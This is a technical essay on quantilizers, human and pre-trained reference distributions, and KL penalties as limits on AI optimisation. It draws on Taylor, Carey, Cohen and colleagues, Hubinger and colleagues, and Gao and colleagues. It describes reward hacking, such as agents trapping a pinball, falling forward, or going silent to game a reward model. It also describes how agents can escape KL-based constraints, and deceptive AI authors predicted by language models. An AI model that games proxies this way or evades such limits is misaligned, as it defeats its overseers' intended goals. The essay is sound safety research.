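The reference can be what a person would do in the agent's place, rather than what would happen without the agent. People already judge solutions in roughly this way. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky argued that many people in 2008 thought AI had made no progress because people give little credit to obvious solutions. The programs of the time did worse than the solutions a person thinks of immediately, which have most of the probability under a human reference. A program could therefore do far better than random choice and still score close to zero on this measure.

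Scores that use human behaviour as the reference are easy to interpret. Ten bits for plan E means that about one person in a thousand would do as well. But Yudkowsky doubts that human impressiveness can serve as a basic measure, because it depends on how people approach a problem. Someone who sees that a single program can produce many solutions gives them no more credit in total than they would give for writing the program. Deep Blue's programmers saw the chess computer as one achievement, although it had to search for good moves in every game.

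The baseline also changes as people learn and gain new tools. If one person in a thousand could multiply two ten-digit numbers within a minute before calculators existed, a correct answer scored 10 bits then and scores almost nothing now. The score also depends on which people the baseline includes. Suppose a tenth of the population are experts who pick plan E 1% of the time, and nobody else ever picks it. E scores 10 bits against the whole population but only 6.6 against the experts.

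### The case for limiting an agent by human behaviour

Taylor argues for the human reference on the grounds that what people commonly do is seldom catastrophic. A designer who tells an AI system to make money on the stock market may forget to add that it must not crash the market. Traders make money every day without crashing it, so a system that stays close to their behaviour will probably avoid a crash too. Carey compares the designer to a teacher who can leave something out of the instructions as long as the demonstrations show it.

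MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper gives the example of a system that is supposed to cure cancer and lowers cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. This might score well on a carelessly chosen proxy, but hardly any doctor would do it. The same reasoning applies to a system that could serve almost any goal better by seizing control of resources.

A human reference also answers an objection to satisficing, or accepting any plan that reaches some threshold of utility. A satisficer could reach its threshold by building a maximiser and leaving the work to it. If a person would build such a machine once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would build it at most once in ten million. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI, defines a quantilizer partly by its human-like actions, though it describes the idea as more of a theoretical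 tool than a practical design.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a reason to distrust large departures from the present state, though it does not discuss quantilizers. In its model, the world has several valuable features, resources are limited, and the proxy measures only some of the features. Maximising the proxy drives every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources still spent on that feature could be used to raise the proxy instead.

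Suppose true utility is happiness plus beauty, and resources allow any combination for which 2^happiness + 2^beauty is at most 20. Maximising a proxy that measures only happiness leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, for a true utility of 4.25. This is worse than starting with 3 units of each, which has a true utility of 6, but better than starting with 2 units of each, which has a true utility of 4. Neth concludes that maximising the proxy ends badly if the present world is reasonably balanced, meaning that some unmeasured feature is above its minimum and every feasible world that minimises it is worse than the present one. If ordinary human behaviour maintains such a balance, plans that destroy the balance are improbable under a human reference.

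### Taylor's guarantee

Let D(a) be the reference probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of taking it, and c(a) its hidden cost. Taylor assumes that c(a) is never negative, so the proxy may overstate an action's true utility but never understates it. Since a quantilizer's likelihood ratios never exceed 1/q, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

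Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the reference's. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of human behaviour, and one with q = 0.01 has at most a hundred times. Designers can use this bound without knowing which actions have hidden costs, as long as they have grounds for thinking that the average hidden cost of human behaviour is low.

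Suppose that plan E in the five-plan example does 1,000 units of hidden harm and the other plans do none. People pick E one time in a thousand, so copying them does 1 unit of harm on average. The quantilizer with q = 0.05 picks E 2% of the time, so its average harm is 20. This equals the theorem's bound, because all the hidden harm comes from a plan near the top of the ranking. Under the uniform reference, the average harm is 200, and the quantilizer with the same q always picks E and does 1,000 units of harm. The theorem still holds, but its bound of 200/0.05 = 4,000 is useless, since even a maximiser does only 1,000.

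A limit on hidden cost does not make quantilizing worthwhile. The human-reference quantilizer has an average proxy utility of 3.14, and subtracting its hidden cost of 20 gives a true utility of −16.86. Copying people does far better, with a proxy utility of 0.91 and a hidden cost of 1, for a true utility of −0.09.

If E's hidden harm is 100, copying people gives 0.81 and the quantilizer with q = 0.05 gives 1.14. The best choice is q = 0.25, which keeps plans C, D and E and gives 1.83. A larger q would include plan B, whose utility of 1 would lower the average, while a smaller q would pick C less often and E more often. If E's hidden harm is below 7, E is still better than D after subtracting the harm, and an agent that knew this should always pick E. The best q therefore depends on how large the hidden harm might be.

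### Why no other strategy has a better trade-off

Many other strategies also stay near human behaviour, but Taylor proved that none of them gets more proxy utility than a quantilizer with the same guaranteed limit on hidden cost. Suppose designers know only that the reference has an average hidden cost of at most k. A strategy S multiplies the reference probability of some action a by the largest factor, t. All of the hidden cost could come from a, which has probability D(a) under the reference. The cost of a would then be k/D(a), and since S takes it with probability t × D(a), S would have an expected cost of t × k. By the same argument as for the quantilizer, no other arrangement of costs gives S a higher expected cost, so t × k is the lowest limit that anyone can guarantee for S. If S ever takes an action that has no probability under the reference, its expected cost has no guaranteed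 limit.

The quantilizer with q = 1/t gets as much proxy utility as possible without multiplying any action's probability under D by more than t. It starts with the action that has the highest proxy utility and works down the ranking, giving each action probability t × D(a) until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other strategy under the same limit must give a lower-ranked action some probability that a higher-ranked one could have had.

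The table compares five strategies under the human reference, assuming that people's average hidden cost is at most 1.

| Strategy | Average proxy utility | Largest possible hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy people | 0.91 | 1 |
| Best-of-20 | 2.78 | 19.8 |
| Always pick D | 3.00 | 20.4 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | 3.14 | 20.0 |
| Always pick E | 10.00 | 1,000 |

The quantilizer beats always picking D on both counts. Best-of-20 has a slightly lower limit on cost, but a quantilizer with the same limit of 19.8 would average 3.13.

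Carey points out a problem for agents that choose one action by maximising a weighted sum of proxy utility and similarity to human behaviour. When actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does, each single action has a reference probability of zero. The chosen action could therefore do any amount of hidden harm, however much weight the agent gives to similarity.

Taylor's theorem is for designers who know only the average hidden cost, and its proof assumes that the costs fall wherever they do the most damage. If every action had the same hidden cost, the choice of action would not affect it, and a maximiser would do best. A designer who knows something about which actions have high hidden costs could also do better than the quantilizer by avoiding them.

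### Carey's three cases

Carey considers the case where the proxy can also understate an action's true utility, so that some actions have hidden gains. The designers still know that copying people has an average hidden cost of at most k, but gains on some actions may now offset large costs on others.

**Hidden gains have a limit.** If no hidden gain exceeds g, then c(a) + g is never negative and Taylor's argument applies to that sum. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is then at most

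k/q + g(1 − q)/q.

The second term is needed because a quantilizer may keep the plans with hidden costs and drop those with hidden gains. Suppose plans A to D each have a hidden gain of 1 and E has a hidden cost of 999. When people choose the plan, the expected gains and costs cancel exactly, so k = 0. The quantilizer with q = 0.05 still has an expected hidden cost of 0.02 × 999 − 0.98 × 1 = 19, which again equals the bound. Carey proves that a quantilizer still gives the best guarantee, counting q = 1 (pure imitation) as a quantilizer.

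If hidden costs have a limit but hidden gains do not, a maximiser is guaranteed the highest proxy utility minus the largest possible hidden cost, and an imitator is guaranteed people's average proxy utility minus k. The better of these two guarantees is the best available. (Carey's statement of the theorem puts the ceiling at the worse of the two, which contradicts these guarantees, but the proof supports the better one.) A quantilizer does badly here because every plan it keeps could have the largest possible hidden cost, while huge hidden gains on the plans it drops keep the average hidden cost of human behaviour low.

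Only exact imitation of people gives any guarantee against hidden harm. Every other strategy takes some action more often than people do and another less often. If the first action has a hidden harm and the second a hidden benefit, sized so that they cancel out on average for people, the strategy does net harm on average. Scaling up both effects together increases that harm without limit.

The next table gives the guaranteed true utility of three strategies in the five-plan example when people's average hidden cost is at most 0.1.

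| Limits on hidden costs and gains | Copy people | Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | Always pick E |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gains, any costs | 0.81 | 1.83 | −90 |
| Costs of at most 5, any gains | 0.81 | −2.77 | 5 |
| Costs of at most 20, any gains | 0.81 | −17.77 | −10 |
| Any costs, any gains | 0.81 | None | None |

The case for quantilizing therefore depends on the proxy leaving out dangers but no large benefits. This is plausible for some narrow tasks, such as a pinball game that Carey uses, in which the agent loses hidden points for trapping the ball in one place and can never gain any. It is much less plausible for an agent with broad freedom to act in the world, whose actions may have long chains of good and bad consequences. Quantilizers can still succeed without a guarantee, however, and Carey's outperformed maximisers even in two test environments where the theorem gave no guarantee.

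### Rare harmful acts that score well

An act can be rare among people because it is wrong or illegal, and still have a high proxy utility. Suppose one trader in 1,000 would commit a fraud that earns more than any honest trade. A quantilizer that ranks trades by profit commits the fraud 10% of the time with q = 0.01, and every time with q = 0.001. If the fraud does $1 million of damage, the average hidden cost of copying traders is $1,000 per decision, and q = 0.01 raises it to $100,000. Taylor's guarantee holds in both cases, but it limits the expected cost only relative to the human average, which here is not low enough to make the quantilizer safe.

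That average is hard to estimate when rare acts cause nearly all of the cost. Someone who watched 1,000 independent decisions by traders would have a 37% chance of seeing no fraud, and might conclude that the hidden cost was zero. Choosing more skilled people as the reference can also raise the risk. With the experts who pick plan E 1% of the time, the quantilizer with q = 0.05 picks it 20% of the time, so a hidden cost of 1,000 on E adds 200 to the average cost.

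Harmful acts may not be rare in the reference if people are already trying to raise the same proxy. Neth describes a university department that maximises its publication count, whose members submit many variations of the same paper to journals. If a tenth of researchers do this and they have the highest counts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will always do it too. A human reference protects best when the people in it cared about the true goal rather than the proxy.

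MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose that an honest attempt at a very hard exam gets full marks once in a million tries, that people cheat once in a thousand, and that cheating always works. A quantilizer with a q small enough to get full marks reliably will then cheat about 99.9% of the time. If nearly everyone already gets full marks, lowering q gains almost nothing but can still multiply the hidden harm.

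### Acts that are harmless when a person does them

Taylor's bound depends on what would happen if the AI system took the actions people take, which can differ from what happens when people take them. A pilot who switches off the autopilot is usually safe, because the pilot can fly the plane by hand. The same action by a system that cannot fly the plane may be fatal, even if the system takes it with exactly the same probability as the pilot.

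An action that is harmless when one person takes it can also become harmful when many copies of an agent take it at once. One person who sells a thousand shares barely moves the market, but a million copies of an agent selling at the same moment could cause the crash that the human reference was supposed to prevent. If the total damage grows with the square of the number of simultaneous sellers, each sale by one of a thousand copies does a thousand times as much damage as a sale by a single person. The average hidden cost of one trader's behaviour is then a thousand times too low, even before the quantilizer multiplies it by up to 1/q. Neth makes a similar point about faulty proxies in general, which can do far more harm through an AI system deployed across the planet than through one person. Repetition over time is also a problem, since MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in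 repeated games.

### Lost benefits and a ceiling on performance

A quantilizer can also lose benefits that people produce without being told to. Suppose one researcher in a hundred spends years on original work that has a hidden value of 1,000 but produces very few papers. Copying a researcher at random therefore gains 10 in hidden value on average. A quantilizer that ranks careers by publication count and keeps the top tenth never does the original work, so it loses the whole gain. The loss doesn't appear in the score, because the proxy utility still goes up.

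Even when the proxy is accurate, a human reference limits how far an agent can exceed human performance. If plan E really is worth 10, the quantilizer with q = 0.05 still averages only 3.14. More generally, when proxy utility is never negative, Taylor's inequality bounds it as well as hidden cost, so a quantilizer's average proxy utility is at most 1/q times the human average.

On the rank measure, a quantilizer scores an average of log₂(1/q) + 1.44 bits against a continuous reference, where 1.44 is the average score for copying the reference. Each halving of q adds one bit and doubles the limit on hidden cost. Suppose people would find the best plan once in a billion tries. To have an even chance of choosing it, the quantilizer needs q = 2 × 10⁻⁹, which raises the limit to 500 million times the average hidden cost of human behaviour. If that average is one cent per decision, the guarantee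 allows $5 million per decision.

Taylor suggests a partial way around this, which MIRI calls "targeted-impact" quantilization. The designers specify a domain in which the agent must have a low impact, and allow it a larger impact elsewhere. They must then know in advance where the danger is, which the original guarantee did not require.

Neth considers a limit that needs no human reference, which is to maximise the proxy only until true utility begins to fall. This could reach plans that people would almost never find, but someone has to notice the fall in time, and Neth warns that effects may be delayed or hard to measure. A quantilizer doesn't need this monitoring, but its designers have to judge beforehand how much hidden harm human behaviour causes, including harm from acts so rare that the designers may never have seen one.

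## Whether human behaviour can be learned well enough to serve as the reference

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the quantilizer uses the true probabilities of human actions. Nobody knows these probabilities, so designers use a record of what some people did to train an imitator, a model that predicts what people would do. The imitator then serves as the reference distribution.

### Errors on rare actions

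Suppose the record contains 1,000 choices among the five plans. Plan A will appear about 400 times, give or take 15, so its estimated probability is typically off by about 4%. Plan E should appear once, but like the traders' fraud it has a 37% chance of not appearing at all, and it has a 26% chance of appearing at least twice. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 should pick E with a probability of 2%. If it takes the recorded frequencies as its reference, that probability falls to 0 when E is missing from the record and rises to at least 4% when E appears two or more times.

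An imitator that only repeats recorded actions is of little use in new situations, so most imitators give some probability to actions they have never seen. Suppose no person would ever choose plan F, which has a proxy utility of 20. One rule for unseen cases adds one to every count, which gives F a probability of 1/1,006. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 then picks F 2% of the time, and one with q = 0.001 picks it 99% of the time. Because people never pick F, Taylor's guarantee puts no limit on the harm from picking it.

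More generally, if the imitator assigns total probability ε to actions people never take, a quantilizer can take them with probability up to ε/q, as with the hostile hypotheses in the universal prior. Stronger optimisation therefore requires a more accurate imitator, especially for the actions with the least data.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured errors in learned probabilities using an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew. They trained one language model on web text, treated its output as the language, and trained other models on a million sequences of that output. The new models gave sequences from the language too little probability, especially the rarest ones. They gave too much to sequences that the researchers had scrambled by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing words. Training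 on 30 million sequences reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. These models were of the GPT-2 generation, so the size of the errors may be different for current models.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring. It shows that best-of-n succeeds when a model gives enough probability to rare, good answers, a property called coverage, and that training to predict text improves coverage faster than it improves average accuracy. If people take some action once in 10,000 decisions and the record misses it, an imitator that rules it out has an infinite KL divergence from human behaviour but lacks only 0.01% of that behaviour. However, coverage detects only actions that the imitator makes too improbable, so it misses any that the imitator makes too probable, such as plan F.

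Errors can also accumulate over a long task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, notes that an imitator's small mistakes lead it into situations that no demonstration covers. If it has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and never recovers, it loses on average about half a step of a ten-step task, but 37 steps of a hundred-step task. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), the loss grows with the square of the task's length in the worst case, but a 2024 result shows that the amount of data needed does not have to grow with length if total costs are bounded and the imitator uses the same parameters at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some control problems a simple imitator's error in use is exponentially larger than its error in training.

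### Carey's experiments

Carey tested learned quantilizers on three standard tasks, altering the rewards so that the proxy differed from the true utility. The tasks were Mountain Car, in which a car must get out of a valley and reach a finish line; Hopper, which uses a simulated one-legged robot; and Video Pinball, an Atari game.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy utility | True utility | What the maximiser did |
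|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right, at every step | Minus one for every step taken | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before falling plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

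Carey played Mountain Car by hand, recorded the Hopper runs with a student volunteer, and took the pinball games from a public dataset. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy utility and trained a neural network to copy the actions in the top fraction q, for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. A plain imitator copied all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning agent maximised the proxy.

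The quantilizers got more true utility than the maximiser in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, but those with larger values of q did not improve on imitation substantially. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Taylor's guarantee applied only to pinball, where there were no hidden gains.

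The pinball result doesn't contradict the guarantee, which sets a minimum for true utility but doesn't promise that a quantilizer will beat imitation. But a working quantilizer should get higher game scores as q falls, whatever the hidden costs are, and the pinball quantilizers did not reliably do so. Carey mentions that errors could have come from having only samples of human behaviour and from networks that only approximated the target distribution. The amount of data probably mattered, since the top 1% of the demonstrations is 38 runs in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and only 4 in pinball, where the network also had to learn from images.

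Luck may have contributed too. A pinball game can score highly because the ball bounced well, which a network can't reproduce by copying the player's actions. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives a gambling example in which agents trained to imitate high-scoring runs fail even with unlimited data. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calculates how much an agent can gain by copying only successful runs. In a task with a single decision, the relative gain in the success rate is (standard deviation / mean)², where both are taken over the success rates of the available actions. Suppose a player chooses equally often between two shots, one of which leads to a top-tenth score 9% of the time and the other 11%. Copying the top tenth of games raises the frequency of the better shot from 50% to 55%, but raises the chance of a top-tenth score from 10% to only 10.1%.

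Russo also proves that copying successful runs exactly never lowers the success rate, and that if the success rate barely rises, the policy hardly changes. This suggests diagnosing the pinball result by comparing the quantilizer's action probabilities with the plain imitator's. If they were almost the same, the choice of actions probably had little influence on which games scored highly. If they were very different and the score still did not rise, the network probably had too few games to learn well.

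The other two tasks need different explanations. In Mountain Car, proxy utility rose as q fell, so the selection worked and the proxy was probably a poor guide to true utility. In Hopper, people who leaned further forward also tended to do better, so choosing the top demonstrations also selected for better performance. The Hopper agents also departed from the theory by using the average of the predicted movements at each joint instead of sampling one. If half the demonstrators push a joint forward and half push it back, the average is to hold it still, which none of them does. Taylor's limit on likelihood ratios does not cover such an agent, so the Hopper result, the best in the experiments, gives little direct support to the theorem.

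### Why more data may not be enough

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that even an ideal imitator is an unreliable reference. They study agents that maximise reward while keeping their KL divergence from the imitator below a limit. Training makes KL(human ‖ imitator) small, and the limit keeps KL(agent ‖ imitator) small, but KL(agent ‖ human) can still be infinite. Suppose people never choose plan F, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% and scales down the probabilities of the other plans proportionally. KL(human ‖ imitator) is then only 0.014 bits. For an agent that always chooses F, KL(agent ‖ imitator) is 6.6 bits and KL(agent ‖ human) is infinite.

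Their main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts. It starts with the simplicity weights of the universal prior and adjusts them as it observes the person. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose an event E that is simple to describe and has never happened.
2. For each hypothesis about the person, construct a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then follows a policy that gets nearly the highest possible utility.
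3. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. The observations cannot reduce this share, because the two hypotheses have made identical predictions so far.
4. When E happens, the imitator must therefore give the high-utility policy a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). An agent that switches to this policy has a divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits over the rest of its life.

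The extra length is

Δ = K(utility function) + K(E) + K(target) + d,

where the target is a number that the search for a good policy needs, and d is the length of the code for the search itself. If Δ is 200 bits, an agent with a lifetime budget of 200 bits can abandon human behaviour completely once E happens. Spread over a million actions, this is 0.0002 bits per action, which looks like almost perfect imitation.

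More data on human behaviour improves the bound only indirectly, by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem matters only if the budget is larger than Δ. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges from its reference by at most 6.6 bits, and no ordinary program for finding a near-optimal policy is that short. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against large budgets than against small ones. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal imitator is unrealistic, so they looked for a similar effect in a real language model.

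### The silent teacher

In their experiment, an agent plays a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral, with no further training, writes the student's lines and also serves as the reference for the teacher. The agent's reward is how positive the student's replies are, as scored by a separate model. Each conversation lasts 256 tokens (words or parts of words), over which the agent has a total budget of 10 or 20 nats (14.4 or 28.9 bits).

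The agents learned to send empty messages, and the student then tended to send empty replies, which the reward model scored as neutral (0.5 out of 1). Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, the language model predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. The agents with a 20-nat divergence budget also switched from double to single spacing, which let them fit more rewarded replies into the conversation. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents sent empty messages about as often and the 20-nat agents sent them more often, even though the budget per token was smaller.

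When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model above the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. With 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond with silence to a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you", so they infer that the agent is further from human behaviour than from the model.

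That inference is plausible but indirect, because nobody knows how often real teachers stay silent. Mixtral's training text may include damaged transcripts with missing lines, which could make silence more common in its data than among real teachers. In that case the model may have learned correctly from a poor record of how teachers behave. Cohen and colleagues also point out that the experiment leaves part of the theory untested, because the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its being the best way to earn this reward.

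### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every hypothesis whose current weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns. If it keeps three hypotheses that give plan B probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and plan F probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, it gives B 0.30 and F 0. The resulting probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

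If the true hypothesis is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person. Requests for help also become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite.

The proof requires α to be smaller than δ times the true hypothesis's initial weight, so that the imitator keeps that hypothesis with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Human behaviour takes a very long program to describe, so this weight is tiny. With α this small, the imitator keeps a huge number of hypotheses and might ask for help constantly for a very long time. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute the imitator, so they could not test it.

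Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a related method that runs on existing models. It draws an answer from one of several models and is more likely to accept it if even the models that assign it the lowest probabilities give it a fair amount. If it accepts nothing after R attempts, it gives no answer. The chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, where the user chooses s. If the two safest models produce harmful answers 0.05% of the time on average, the risk with ten attempts is at most 0.5%. But even harmless models may agree too rarely for the method to produce many answers, and it gives little protection against an error that all the models share, such as every imitator overestimating how often teachers stay silent.

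Another approach is to make the reward estimate pessimistic, rather than the reference. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that agents trained on such a reward did better without a KL limit than with one, although they moved far from the reference. In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader similarly argued that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. This is a good reason to want more than imitation, but it requires the reward to stay accurate for unfamiliar plans, and a human reference was supposed to remove that requirement.

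### Conditioning on unusually good work

Designers can also ask a text predictor for excellent work by giving it the opening of a document that only an excellent author would write. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, warn that the predictor may infer that the author is an AI. For example, an exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 continued an article on the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer", though the paper notes that the model's later training may have encouraged this.

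A quantilizer implicitly conditions on a high score, because it samples only from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. Suppose AI systems wrote 1% of the documents a predictor learned from. If 1 in 100 human documents and 1 in 20 AI documents meet a modest standard, AI systems wrote about 5% of the documents that meet it. If 1 in a million human documents and 1 in 1,000 AI documents meet a very high standard, AI systems wrote about 91% of those. Lowering q can therefore turn a mostly human reference into a mostly AI one, even if the predictor has learned its data perfectly.

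Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that the predicted AI may have harmful aims and write text that manipulates its readers. A predictor can predict such an AI without having seen examples of one, as long as it assigns some probability to one existing. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million chance that a powerful, deceptive AI already exists and would produce the requested document. If the chance of a person producing that document is lower, the AI is the more likely author. How likely this is depends on the probabilities that predictors actually assign, but the change in authorship in the previous example can happen without harmful aims.

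The possible remedies all have drawbacks. Training only on text from before AI writing became common excludes recent knowledge. Removing AI text from the data requires a reliable way to detect it, and an AI could still influence what people write. Designers could also ask only for work that people might plausibly produce, which for a quantilizer means keeping q fairly large. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a more general reason for such restraint, which is that training does not constrain what a model does when someone asks it for a higher score than any in its data.

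### A test with known probabilities

LeBrun and colleagues' method could help settle whether learned references are good enough. Researchers could use a model in place of the person, so that they know the true probabilities, and train an imitator on samples of that model's behaviour. They would then train an agent to maximise a flawed proxy while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator within a fixed limit, and measure the agent's divergence from the original model.

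If that divergence stayed close to the budget as the agent became stronger and the situations less familiar, the learned reference would be adequate for budgets of that size. If it far exceeded the budget and more training data did not reduce it, Cohen and colleagues' concern would apply to practical imitators as well as ideal ones. The second result would be more informative, because a neural network is probably easier for another network to imitate than a person is.

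## The view that the reference should be the model before further training

If designers use the model as it was before further training as the reference, they don't have to estimate human behaviour, where small errors about rare actions can undo the guarantee. A language model computes a probability for every token it might write next, so designers can calculate exactly how likely the earlier model was to give any response. They can also sample from it as often as they like and test its behaviour before training it further.

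The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train an initial model to copy good example responses. People then compare pairs of its responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning raises the predicted reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the reinforcement learning step typically includes a KL penalty for departing from a reference model, often the initial model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that the reward model learned from comparisons of the initial model's responses, so the penalty keeps the new model's responses close to those on which the reward model is accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the initial model also supplies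 fluent language and a tendency to follow instructions.

### The policy that a KL penalty produces

Let p₀(y) be the probability that the earlier model gives response y, and r(y) its reward. Training looks for new probabilities p(y) that maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / p₀(y)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is the earlier model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

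p*(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β).

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) gives a short proof. Writing r(y) as β ln e^(r(y)/β) and combining the two sums turns the objective into β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when p = p*.

In the five-plan example with the trained-model reference, plan E starts with a probability of 5%. Further training raises this to 21% with a penalty of β = 5, 73% with β = 2 and 99% with β = 1. Unlike a quantilizer's choice, this result depends on the size of the rewards. If E were worth 3.1 instead of 10, its probability with β = 2 would be 8%. Two responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other, because the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. A response that the earlier model could never give stays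 impossible.

Z is a sum over all possible texts, which nobody can compute, so training takes many small steps that raise the penalised reward. Training may stop well short of p* or arrive at a different distribution.

### Best-of-n against a quantilizer

Best-of-n needs no training. Let u be the share of the earlier model's responses that are no better than a response y. When ties are negligible, best-of-n multiplies the probability of y by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is never more than n. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) use this formula in *InfAlign* to study models whose responses are selected this way. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same maximum multiplier, but it multiplies the probability of every response in the top 1/n by n and rules out the rest.

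| | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio | 100 | 100 |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats (5.2 bits) | 4.6 nats (6.6 bits) |
| Chance of a response outside the top 1% | 37% | 0% |
| Average percentile | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Average rank measure | 7.5 bits | 8.1 bits |

The divergence is ln 100 for the quantilizer and ln 100 − 99/100 for best-of-100, where the bound that Beirami and colleagues proved is exact. As n grows, the gap between the two approaches one nat, or 1.44 bits.

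The quantilizer and best-of-100 can each multiply the earlier model's expected hidden cost by at most 100. Under that limit, the quantilizer reaches a higher average percentile, as Taylor's theorem implies. At the same KL divergence, best-of-100 reaches the higher average percentile. A quantilizer with best-of-100's divergence of 3.6 nats has q = 0.027 and an average percentile of 98.7.

### How true reward rises and then falls

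In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI made the classic measurements of what happens as a model moves away from this reference. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the true reward.

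True reward rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

- for best-of-n, d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently and returns to zero at about 7.4 times its peak divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000.

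Larger proxies reached higher peaks. Language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger model did not over-optimise more.

Divergence grows very differently under the two methods. Best-of-n only selects among the initial model's responses, so its divergence grows roughly as ln n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the last step, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore needed much more divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true reward and to lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods optimise. Divergence also includes changes that do not affect the reward, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot.

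The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward. A response's rank measure rises with its proxy reward, so the rank measure would probably be a fairer way to compare the methods than the divergence, even with the same reference.

Gao and colleagues also found that the true reward depended only on the divergence the model had reached, regardless of the penalty's strength, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Penalised models got more proxy reward at a given divergence but no measurable gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

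*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, so over-optimisation is not limited to one training algorithm.

### Finding the peak

The average true reward can peak early. Suppose the true reward equals the proxy percentile, except in the top 5%, where it is zero. The average true reward is then 0.45 for a single sample, 0.62 for best-of-4, and 0.07 for best-of-50.

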